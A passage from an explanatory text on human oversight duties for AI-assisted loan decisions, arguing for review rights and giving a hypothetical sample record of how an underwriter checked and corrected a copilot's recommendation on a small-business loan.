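There is still a good case for keeping the duties. As noted in the earlier discussion of appeals, catching a wrong decline may be worth little to the lender but a great deal to the applicant. A right to human review makes the lender consider the applicant's challenge even when doing so is unprofitable.

A legal duty can also help a lender's own employees argue for proper review. The Wells Fargo manager who had to abandon her trial of proper checking might have had more success if she could have cited a rule requiring enough time for reviewers. But the bank was already breaking the rules on sworn statements, so such a rule may change little without inspection.

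Oversight duties are easiest to defend where they give applicants a way to contest a decision or require evidence that review works. A rule that a person must review every file is harder to justify. On the car loans described earlier, it might have raised costs and replaced good decisions with worse ones. Green's proposal to demand evidence first still seems a better response to weak review than abolishing oversight duties, which wouldn't make any tool more accurate.

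### A sample record for one reviewed loan

The record below is a hypothetical example of what the bakery's bank might have kept if it had a working review process. None of these laws prescribes this form. It combines what an examiner, a court or the owner might later want to know. Most of it can come from the software's log, so the reviewer has to write only her judgement and reasons. Under Regulation B, an American lender must generally keep an application and the information used to evaluate it for 25 months after notifying a consumer, or 12 months after notifying a small business.

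A complete record proves only that someone followed the steps on one file, so the last row refers to a test of the whole team.

| Entry | Example | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Scoring model 4.2 and memo drafter 2.1 | Which versions to test if an error recurs |
| Reviewer | Underwriter with authority to approve or decline up to $500,000, assigned 18 files that day | She had the power to change the result and the time to check it |
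| Documents opened | Tax return at 10:03, lease at 10:12 | She saw the sources before deciding |
| First judgement, locked at 10:20 | "$78,000 of regular cash. Lease ends in fourteen months. Probably decline." | She formed a view before seeing the recommendation |
| Copilot's recommendation, shown at 10:20 | Approve $250,000 over seven years, ratio 1.28 | What the tool proposed before anyone changed an input |
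| Correction at 10:22 | Removed an $18,000 insurance payout, with a link to the page of the tax return. The rerun gave a ratio of 1.04 and a recommendation to decline | Who changed the figure, and on what evidence |
| Decision at 10:25 | Declined as requested | A person made the final decision |
| Reasons sent to the owner | "Your regular cash flow of $78,000 is too low for yearly debt payments of $75,000 under our minimum ratio of 1.25. The lease on your shop also ends before the loan would." | The reasons are specific and match the facts used |
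| Review offered | A different underwriter will look again if the owner sends a signed lease renewal and a plan with yearly debt payments of $62,400 or less, or believes a figure is wrong | The owner can contest the decision |
| Team's latest test | Caught 48 of 60 planted errors and wrongly overrode 2 of 60 sound files | Review works on more than this one file |
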